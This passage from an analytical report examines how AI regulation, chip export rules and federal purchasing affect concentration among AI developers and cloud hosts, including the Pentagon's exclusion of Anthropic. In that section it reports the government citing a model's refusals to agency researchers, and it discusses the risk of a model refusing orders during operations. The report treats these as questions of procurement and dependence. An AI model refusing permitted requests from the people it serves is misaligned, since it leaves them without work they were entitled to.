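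A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17% on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared market shares. Ten equal vendors give an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. A 17% increase would raise it to 0.117, equivalent to about eight and a half equal vendors. The rise in concentration came mainly from vendors that handle personal data, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook.

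Vendor use and overall concentration returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018. The change lasted only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Johnson and colleagues' results support the claim that a costly law can favour the largest suppliers, but suggest that the effect may fade where enforcement is weak.

The GDPR should have a stronger effect than the AI laws, for two reasons. It applied to small vendors as well as large ones, whereas the American frontier laws exempt any developer below 10^26 training operations. Websites also shared legal responsibility for what their vendors did with visitors' data, so dropping an obscure vendor was an easy way to reduce risk. A bank that uses a small developer's model takes on no comparable liability under the California or New York law.

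Other differences could make an AI law more harmful. Websites could restore a vendor by adding back a few lines of code, but an AI developer that has closed down cannot easily reassemble its chips and researchers. The AI market also begins with far fewer companies, so losing even one matters more. Customers may also react as websites did, even without a legal reason. An exempt start-up that saves money by not publishing a safety framework might lose a hospital's contract to a company that publishes one.

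### Do the leading companies want regulation?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep newcomers out. This is called regulatory capture. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Critics saw an example of regulatory capture in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models.

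The suspicion returned in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all supported a slower pace of development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. One answer, based on Stigler's theory, is that they do not expect it to bankrupt them. But the executives may also believe that the technology is dangerous, and their public statements fit either explanation.

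Companies' actions before a legislative vote are better evidence. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that also applied above 10^26 operations. Their opposition suggests they did not expect the law to protect them from competition. Milder laws could still protect large companies, since a company may fight a costly rule and then welcome a cheaper one that its rivals would struggle with.

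Supporters of thresholds reply that small developers are exempt. Altman asked for such an exemption in 2023. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the FRONTIER Act focuses oversight on the largest developers (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), and its tiers would place the most expensive duties on the companies best able to pay. A law written to protect those companies would more likely have applied the same duties to everyone.

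However, the exemption protects companies that currently pose little threat to the leaders. The developers that matter most for competition are trying to grow from 10^25 operations to 10^27, and they will all have to cross the threshold. The leaders could also influence the details after a law has passed. For example, the FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to describe how it incorporates widely accepted industry practices, which the leading companies largely create. If inspectors came to treat a safety team of two hundred as normal, a newcomer with twenty researchers would have trouble passing an audit, even though Congress had never voted to require a team that large.

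Reporting duties at today's American thresholds probably keep out very few developers. Any company that reaches 10^26 operations has already spent far more on computing than it is likely to spend on reports, and the heavier duties start only after it has grown. The EU's lower threshold could discourage a few more, because spending $10 million a year on compliance would add a lot to the cost of a $14 million training run. Even there, the cost of competing with the leading developers would probably stop a company before the reporting duties did.

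### Why a licence would be different

The delay from licensing can do a small developer serious harm even if the application is free. The median leading model in Epoch AI's ranking stayed on top for only about seven weeks, so a model that was the best in the world when its developer applied could be overtaken before a 90-day review ended.

An established company can keep selling its previous model while a new one is under review, but a newcomer with its first model has nothing to sell. If the newcomer's staff and chips cost $40 million a month, a three-month review costs it $120 million, nearly as much as the training run in the earlier calculation. The risk of refusal adds to this cost. If a developer spends $140 million on a model with an 80% chance of approval, the model must bring in at least $175 million if approved for the investment to break even on average, before counting the delay.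 A large company can spread this risk over several models, but a single refusal may bankrupt a start-up.

Medical device approval provides some evidence of how licensing might affect smaller developers. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring out a new kind of high-risk device waited 34% longer for US approval than those that followed, or about seven months. Stern estimated that such a delay adds upwards of 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, which fits the idea that they find delay harder to afford. Approval was much faster where the regulator had published clear guidelines.

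Devices reach the market over years, while an AI model may be out of date in months, so the same wait could do more damage in AI. But approval can also help an unknown company. A hospital that cannot test a start-up's model may trust an official review, and without one it would probably buy from a famous developer. Only start-ups that survive the review get this benefit.

In a statement reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Senator Sanders defends his bill as a check on the powerful, arguing that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Whether the bill's licence would weaken or protect Big Tech companies depends mainly on the compute threshold. If only the five richest developers trained models above it, only they would face delays, and smaller companies could keep releasing models without approval.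 If the threshold were 10^25 operations, a start-up would need approval for a model that cost $14 million to train, and the licence could easily be a bigger obstacle than the price of the chips.

The pause before licensing begins could also either help or hurt smaller developers. It would stop the leaders from advancing and give other developers time to catch up, but only as far as the threshold. If the leaders could keep selling models they had already trained above it, they would face no new rivals at that level until the department was ready to approve one. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* ties the end of the pause to the new department having clear rules and a review process, so delays in setting these up would protect the leaders for longer.

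## Do chip export rules favour the largest American cloud companies?

The United States has written two chip export rules that gave some cloud companies easier terms than others. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let approved American and allied companies build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation, but the government never enforced the rule. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 is in force and exempts American companies of any size from a licence that their competitors need in five countries.

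### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three tiers, listed in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, where buyers faced no limit. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Every other country, such as Poland and Malaysia, was in Tier 2.

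Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 advanced chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on matters such as export controls. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the quota, so most universities and hospitals could have ignored it, and it mattered mainly to companies that wanted to build large data centres.

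BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for companies with "validated end user" status would not have counted against the host country's quota. Companies had to pass a security review to get this status, which could be universal or national. Universal status was for companies with headquarters in Tier 1, and one authorisation would have covered their data centres everywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. National status was open to companies from any country outside Tier 3, but it covered only specified locations and allowed up to about 320,000 chips over two years.

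A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in Tier 1 countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside them, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS also required American companies with this status to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

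An American company with four million chips, roughly the number Epoch AI's estimates imply for Google at the end of 2025, would have had to keep two million in the United States and another million there or in allied countries. It could have placed the last million in Tier 2 countries, with up to 280,000 in Malaysia, more than five times the quota that all of Malaysia's unvalidated buyers would have shared.

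An American company with 100,000 chips worldwide could have placed only 7,000 in Malaysia under the same status. To serve a customer that wanted 30,000 there, it would have needed about 430,000 worldwide. Because the limit was a percentage of a company's total chips, the companies with the most chips could expand the most.

A Malaysian company with national status could have had 320,000 chips in Malaysia, slightly more than even the American company with four million chips could have had there. The rule therefore did not formally reserve Malaysia for American clouds, but getting the status would have been difficult. BIS required chips and data to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified data in the cloud, and also required checks on ownership, staff and suppliers. Hyperscalers already met that standard for many services they sold to American agencies, while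 a Malaysian company would probably have had to start from scratch.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

The White House said it wanted to keep the most advanced training in the United States and allied countries, and to stop adversaries from using American chips for weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Quotas would have limited the buildup of computing power in places where the United States had little control. The security review was meant to make it hard to steal chips or model weights from the largest foreign sites. The 50% and 7% limits also constrained the hyperscalers, which could otherwise have moved most of their training to wherever electricity was cheapest.

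Oracle, an American cloud company smaller than the three hyperscalers, attacked the rule in January 2025. Its executive Ken Glueck argued that it would shrink the foreign market for American suppliers and send business to Chinese ones. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described the rule's design as regulatory capture by Microsoft at Oracle's expense. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution expected that countries under quotas would look for suppliers outside the United States and that this would weaken American leadership in AI.

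Oracle had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the 7% limit supports part of its complaint. A company with a modest fleet and ambitious plans in one Tier 2 country would have reached the limit long before a hyperscaler. The prediction about Chinese suppliers is weaker because it depends on Chinese chipmakers having enough good chips to export.

In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Diffusion Rule shows how an export rule can be written to favour large clouds, but without enforcement, nobody can measure how it would have affected the market.

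### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips after 2022, but they could apparently rent them legally abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The remote-access rule responds to this trade. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives its publication date as November 19, 2026, and confirms that it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. The country tiers, the quotas and both kinds of validated status for data centres are gone.

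Under the new rule, supplying chips to a foreign data centre requires a licence once it provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which makes it possible to convert the limit:

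26,900,000 / 1,700 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 760 chips, just over the limit, costs about $13 million a year. A medium-sized AI company could easily spend that much, and it would take fewer newer chips to reach the limit because each is more powerful.

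Splitting the chips between sites doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work together as one. Using another company as an intermediary doesn't avoid it either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A Singaporean developer that rents 2,000 chips in Thailand and sells its chatbot to a Chinese retailer could therefore create a problem for its host. If the data centre cannot or will not share what it knows about its customers, BIS presumes that the chip seller knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

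These checks also apply after the chips are delivered. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need permission even if its chips arrived lawfully this year. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence. The rule excludes systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

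The separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. About 45 countries now have such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), but the exemption for American recipients covers only the five new ones. The exemption may extend to more countries, because A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can designate them.

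In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the advantage depends on a list of approved companies. BIS normally approves licences for advanced chips there, but a sale needs no licence if the recipient and every end user are on the list. A listed company could therefore start installing chips while an unlisted competitor was still applying for a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes this as trust in vetted companies rather than in the whole country, and notes that the United States can quickly revise the arrangement at any time.

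### Two orders for Kuala Lumpur

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American hyperscaler each order 5,000 chips for neighbouring data centres in Kuala Lumpur.

The Malaysian company's supplier must apply to BIS for a licence. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS will consider American security and foreign policy, the quality of Malaysia's export controls and how well Malaysia cooperates on enforcement. The company has little influence over any of these, so it could run an honest business and still lose its order because of a smuggling case elsewhere in Malaysia or a dispute between the two governments.

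The wait also costs money. If the licence takes four months and chips rent for $2 an hour, the company forgoes up to

5,000 × 2,880 hours × $2 ≈ $29 million

in revenue. It does not have to pay for the chips until they arrive, so its actual loss is smaller. But it may have an empty building and an electricity contract to pay for, and a customer that needs computing power now can go next door.

The hyperscaler's supplier only has to send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. This is clerical work, and an order for 50,000 chips would require little more of it than an order for 5,000.

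Both companies must check their customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the limit on renting to Chinese companies has no exception for data centres that American companies run. If a Chinese video company wanted to rent 1,000 H100s, either host would need BIS's permission. Hyperscalers already have departments that check customers in many countries, whereas the Malaysian company may have to hire people to do it. Cloud companies end up monitoring customers for the regulator, and the largest ones can do this at the lowest cost per customer.

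The exemption from the chip licence depends on a company's nationality, not its size. A small American cloud start-up gets the same treatment as Microsoft, while a large French or Japanese cloud company has to apply for a licence, as the Malaysian company does. The Diffusion Rule was more favourable to companies from allied countries, because it would have let them apply for universal status. Large companies will probably still benefit most from the 2026 exemption, because building data centres overseas takes a lot of capital.

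Malaysian property companies can benefit too. The exemption depends on who receives the chips, so a local company could put up a building and lease it to a hyperscaler without affecting the hyperscaler's exemption. Malaysia might then keep much of the construction work and rent while American companies ran the computers.

If licences are slow or uncertain, American cloud companies should end up hosting a larger share of the models that run in Kuala Lumpur. The effect could be small if BIS approves ordinary Malaysian orders within a few weeks. Both predictions are based on the terms of the rule and ordinary business reasoning, and BIS has had too little time to make enough decisions to test them.

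### The first weeks

EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% on November 17, 2026, the day after BIS released the rule. The fall reflects what investors feared that day. They had at least two reasons for concern, because Malaysian data centres could lose access to chips and could also lose their Chinese customers.

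The loss of Chinese customers seems to worry the industry more. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, quotes a property consultant who said that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out. The consultant expected funding trouble for projects that rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of South-East Asian operators' contracted future capacity "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess, but it fits his account that operators reserved half of their planned electricity for Chinese clients.

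American data centres in Malaysia would lose large Chinese customers under the same control, so if Malaysian companies shrink over the next year, it would be wrong to blame the whole decline on the exemption for American recipients. Another complication is that the United States blacklisted Singapore-based Megaspeed and six related entities on November 24, and the Malaysian government then told data centres not to host or serve them.

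Official investment figures provide only a baseline so far because they predate the rule. Malaysia approved data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion, about US$30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. A better test would compare how many chips reach Malaysian-owned and American-owned sites from now on. BIS will have most of the necessary data, since it receives licence applications for Malaysian buyers and monthly reports for American ones. Licence applications are normally confidential, so outside researchers may have to wait for BIS to publish totals.

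Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have clearly extended its authority to remote access. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose the whole rule. The licence requirement for chips going to the five countries looks safer because it covers physical shipments. A successful lawsuit might let Chinese companies rent computing power again while leaving the American exemption in place.

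### Few hosts can still offer many models

A company can host a model it had no part in creating. Large clouds sell access to models from many developers, and their customers can also install open-weight models on rented chips. If a Malaysian bank moves a model from a local cloud to an American one, hosting becomes more concentrated but model use does not.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index can be used to compare concentration among hosts with concentration among models. Applied to hosts, it gives the chance that two customers picked at random use the same host, and applied to models, the chance that they use the same model.

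In a hypothetical country, three American clouds have 20% of customers each and eight local companies have 5% each. Export rules then cut each local company's share to 2%, and each American cloud grows to 28%. Customers choose among ten models. Half of each American cloud's customers use the model it promotes, and all other customers are spread evenly over the ten. The chance that two customers share a cloud company or a model changes as follows.

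| What the two customers share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The same host | 14% | 24% |
| The same model, if each American cloud promotes a different one | 12% | 14% |
| The same model, if all three promote the same one | 18% | 26% |

These invented numbers show that concentration among hosts can rise a lot while concentration among models barely changes. The result depends on how strongly the clouds steer customers and whether they steer them towards the same model. The clouds have some reason to steer customers, since Google sells its own models and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in model developers. Exclusive contracts would have a stronger effect, because a customer could then get a particular model from only one cloud.

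More American hosting could also widen the choice of models, because the developer of a closed model might trust a hyperscaler with its weights but not a small local host. And a Malaysian hospital can query a model hosted in another country over the internet, unless privacy law or slow connections prevent this.

The Diffusion Rule would have affected models more directly. It restricted transfers of the most advanced closed-weight models to companies that the United States did not trust. A company could not have trained such a model at a validated data centre in a Tier 2 country without BIS's permission. A Malaysian developer could have fine-tuned one there, but with no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training. The rule did not restrict the publication of open weights, so users in these countries might have shifted towards open-weight models and smaller ones.

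The November 2026 rule dropped the control on model weights, but it could still remove some Chinese models from the market. A Chinese company that sells access to its closed model on rented chips in Malaysia now needs BIS's permission to use more than about 760 H100s there. If the company left Malaysia, its customers there would have to use the model from servers in another country or switch to a different model. Chinese open-weight models would be easier to keep available, because a Malaysian or American host could run them for local customers without renting computing power to a Chinese company. BIS's monthly reports won't show how often either happens, because they record chips and buyers but not which models the chips run.

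## How do government authorisation and purchasing narrow the choice of models?

Governments buy AI models as well as regulating them, and their purchases can give millions of officials the same few models. An agency that picks a model for its own staff does not restrict who may own chips or train a competitor, so purchasing is not compute governance. But in the United States, a cloud company needs a security approval before it can sell to most agencies, and the hyperscalers obtained theirs years before most AI developers did. Cheap introductory offers also favour developers that can afford to give their products away.

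### Getting a model approved

A federal agency that wants to use an AI model over the internet normally needs a version that has passed the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, manages the programme, which began in 2011. An independent assessor examines the service's security once, and every agency can then rely on the result.

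FedRAMP's three levels reflect how much harm a breach would do, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm, as with many police, emergency and health systems. In April 2023, 76% of the authorisations that large agencies used were at the moderate level and 17% at the high level. The Defense Department has its own additional levels, with Levels 4 and 5 for sensitive unclassified information and Level 6 for information up to secret. Top-secret networks need a further approval. Each step up requires more separation from ordinary customers, so fewer clouds qualify.

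Eight cloud companies told GAO that they had spent an estimated $300,000 to $3.7 million each on authorisation between 2020 and 2022. The average was about $1.5 million, although some companies left out their own labour. That is a small expense for a developer that spends $140 million on a training run. But a start-up that hosts someone else's open-weight model and expects $2 million a year from federal customers could spend most of its first year's revenue on approval.

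Companies also usually needed an agency to sponsor them, and they told GAO that sponsors were hard to find. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that each sponsorship cost it about $380,000, which is a lot to spend on an unfamiliar product from a small company.

The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) reports that by mid-2024 it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, had averaged under 50 a year for the last five, and had a backlog of more than 75. At that pace, clearing the backlog alone would have taken at least 18 months. The agencies sponsoring the waiting services had already approved them for their own use, so the delay mostly affected everyone else.

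### Entering through an approved cloud

A developer can shorten the process by running its model on a cloud that FedRAMP has already authorised. The model service then inherits the cloud's security measures, and approval takes less time, according to Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024). Suppose an assessment covers 400 requirements, and the host cloud already meets 250 of them with its guards, locked buildings, encrypted disks and network monitoring. The assessor then examines only the other 150, whereas a developer with its own data centre would have to show that it meets all 400.

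OpenAI's models reached agencies through Microsoft, whose Azure OpenAI service gained approval at the high level in August 2024. A year later, OpenAI was still planning to complete a low-level authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise, which it sells itself. Anthropic offered Claude on secret-level systems from late 2024 through Amazon's cloud and the defence contractor Palantir.

Like the export rules, this route narrows the choice of host more than that of model, although the hyperscaler decides which models to offer on its approved cloud. An agency can avoid the cloud by installing an open-weight model on its own machines. FedRAMP's original rules, which GAO cites, exempted private systems that served a single organisation and were housed entirely in federal buildings. But few agencies have enough suitable chips to run a large model for all their staff.

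### What the reforms changed

FedRAMP began a faster process called 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description of a service's security with evidence that software can check. According to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), the reforms also remove the need for an agency sponsor. By July 2025, FedRAMP had completed 114 authorisations in fiscal year 2025, more than twice the total for the whole previous fiscal year (GSA, 2025). MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported that the total for all kinds of cloud service passed 500 in the first half of 2026.

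In August 2025, FedRAMP began fast-tracking authorisation for AI chatbots. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) required a developer to have either demonstrated demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The developer also had to be able to meet the FedRAMP 20x requirements within two months. Famous products could meet these conditions much more easily than unknown ones, and the first service on the priority list was ChatGPT Enterprise.

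AI services with priority also got early access to the next stage. FedRAMP (2026) opened its moderate-level trial in November 2025 only to these services, to companies that had passed the first trial, and to a few kinds of security tool. It received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first approvals in March 2026. Other companies had to wait for the general process to open in August 2026, which gave the early entrants a head start of about nine months.

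By November 2026, 26 services held trial certifications. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* lists 12 at roughly the old low level, including Google's Gemini for Government. It lists ChatGPT among those at roughly the moderate level. Perplexity, an AI search company, had become the first to earn a full certification at the moderate level. Nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, were going through the certification process.

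The number of certified products overstates the choice of models. Some products, such as Filevine's legal software, are not general AI models, and Perplexity lets customers use models from other developers. No service had yet earned a 20x certification at the high level, where agencies still depend on clouds with older approvals. The reforms have therefore helped newcomers most where the data is least sensitive.

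### One dollar for the first year

An approved service still needs a contract. In August 2025 GSA began offering leading AI models through OneGov, a programme that negotiates prices for the whole government. The first prices were close to zero. The table lists the terms reported in FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026), Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*.

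| Developer | Introductory price | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half price for usage until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Introductory price until February 28, 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Introductory price until March 31, 2027 |

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people. A GSA official said that prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. The same official put the savings from the AI offers at $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 per person with access. If GSA measured the savings against ordinary prices, the figure also roughly indicates what agencies would owe without the discounts.

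A nominal first-year price can make a later, higher price hard to refuse. During the cheap year, staff learn the product, write instructions that suit it and connect it to their records. Moving to a competitor then has a one-off cost, S. If the agency pays p a year now, a rival would charge q, and the new contract lasts T years, switching saves money only if

(p − q) × T > S.

A hypothetical agency with 20,000 employees has its annual bill raised from one dollar to $1.8 million. A rival offers an equally good service for $1.5 million a year, but retraining, testing and reconnecting would cost $1 million. Switching would save only $675,000 in fees over a 27-month contract, the length of OpenAI's new deal, so the agency stays. The incumbent could charge up to about $440,000 a year more than the rival before the agency had a financial reason to leave.

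The new terms weaken this effect. Because the OpenAI and Anthropic deals charge for usage and require no minimum, an agency can move one task at a time. While the introductory offers lasted, it could also have bought ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a total of $2.47 and kept its staff familiar with all three. But usage charges can lead to an unexpectedly large bill in a busy month. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports concern about unpredictable costs and dependence on promotional prices.

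A smaller developer that needs $5 a month from each user cannot compete with a product that costs $1 for an entire agency, however good its model is. Large developers can treat a year of free service as advertising. Google also combines its Gemini offer with cloud discounts, so an agency that accepts both becomes more dependent on one company for its model and hosting.

### Rules against lock-in

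Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, tells agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one supplier when they buy AI. Contracts should cover matters such as moving data and models elsewhere, handing over knowledge, licensing and transparent pricing. These terms help an agency recover its records, but they do less to help staff who are used to one model and have written hundreds of instructions for it.

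GSA has since added a contract clause for language models, which took effect for new solicitations on October 19, 2026. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the government keeps broad rights over its data and custom work. Those rights make it easier to give the work to a new supplier. The clause also requires cybersecurity reporting and oversight of subcontractors, which a large company can do more cheaply than a small one. The first draft, in March, would have restricted components that foreign entities developed or controlled. That could have excluded American products built on Chinese open-weight models, but GSA narrowed the restrictions after companies objected.

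Shared platforms make it easier to use several models. GSA's USAi, which opened in August 2025, lets agencies try models from different developers before they buy. The Defense Department's equivalent, GenAI.mil, started in December 2025 with only Gemini and soon announced additions from xAI and OpenAI. Users of such a platform can sometimes switch models simply by choosing from a menu, but the officials who run it can also remove a model for all users at once.

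### Britain's memoranda

The United Kingdom has general agreements with the same companies instead of a nationwide price list. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, and also announced an agreement with Google Cloud in July. The memoranda set out plans to explore uses of AI in public services and, in OpenAI's case, possible investment in British data centres. They are not legally binding and do not commit departments to buy anything.

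Britain's initial security checks are also lighter. Suppliers on G-Cloud, the government's cloud marketplace, largely self-declare how they meet 14 security principles, and each department decides whether those declarations are good enough. Entry is cheaper than under FedRAMP, but a supplier may have to answer the same questions many times.

A memorandum can still give a company an advantage, because its engineers meet officials and learn their needs before any tender begins. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had chosen it to build a trial assistant for the GOV.UK website. The memorandum may have helped, and the quality of Anthropic's bid may have too. British departments remain free to choose other models, and the memoranda contain nothing like a $1 price for the whole government.

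### The exclusion of Anthropic

The US military found out in 2026 how hard it is to remove a model it already uses. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The military then used Anthropic's Claude in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

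The department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted that its technology should not power fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts. The talks failed in February. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and GSA removed Claude from USAi.

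On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally gives to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the decision barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for the department's contracts.

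The department gave itself until September 30, 2026 to end all its activities with Anthropic. It also asked contractors to certify that they were not using Claude. A contractor has to remove Claude from its military work only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It may keep using Claude for its other customers. But a company that sells one product to both an airline and the Air Force might drop Claude from it entirely, since maintaining two versions costs money.

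#### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under section 3252, a military procurement law concerning the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her permanent injunction also covers related actions by other agencies. By October, civilian agencies could buy Claude at the 40% discount.

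The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. According to Steptoe, part of the government's evidence was that the model had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, too,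 required malicious intent.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors that the FASCSA exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

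#### Dependence and substitution

The Pentagon kept using Claude after deciding that it was too risky to buy, which is evidence of dependence. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays CNBC reporting that the Pentagon used the model to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The deadline was almost seven months after the designation, longer than the military would have needed if it could have replaced the model quickly.

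It also shows that substitution was possible. The department had contracts with three other developers of leading models, and within a day of the breakdown OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. On November 20 Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that it was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities, or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses. His answer does not rule out other uses, so the deadline is better evidence of how long the department expected replacement to take than of when it finished. Even a completed replacement would not show that the new models did the work equally well.

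Removing one supplier makes the department's offices more likely to use the same model. If four models each served a quarter of the offices, two offices picked at random would have a 25% chance of using the same one. With three equally used models, the chance would be 33%. The remaining suppliers may also adopt more similar terms, because they have seen what happened to a company that insisted on restrictions. The National Law Review notes that the ruling could let the government use FASCSA against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

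Keeping Claude would have carried a different risk of shared failure. If every unit relied on one model and it refused a type of order, they would all lose its help at once. The department's fear of a refusal during active operations is a good reason to have several suppliers, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from all work, including tasks it permits.

### Where purchasing meets compute rules

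Security approval for government sales can also help a cloud company obtain privileges under compute rules. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule made FedRAMP's high standard a condition of validated status, so hyperscalers could have reused security work already done for American agencies. The November 2026 export rule breaks this link, because its main exemption depends on the buyer's nationality. A future government could restore it by again using FedRAMP to decide which clouds to trust with chips.

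### How much purchasing narrows the choice

For ordinary office work, federal purchasing probably narrows the choice of models only a little more than the market would. The three largest OneGov offers came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies that made all seventeen record-setting models that Epoch AI counted between 2024 and mid-2026. Agencies would probably have chosen mostly the same companies without OneGov. Many might have bought the assistant that came with their Microsoft office software, which would have given them less variety.

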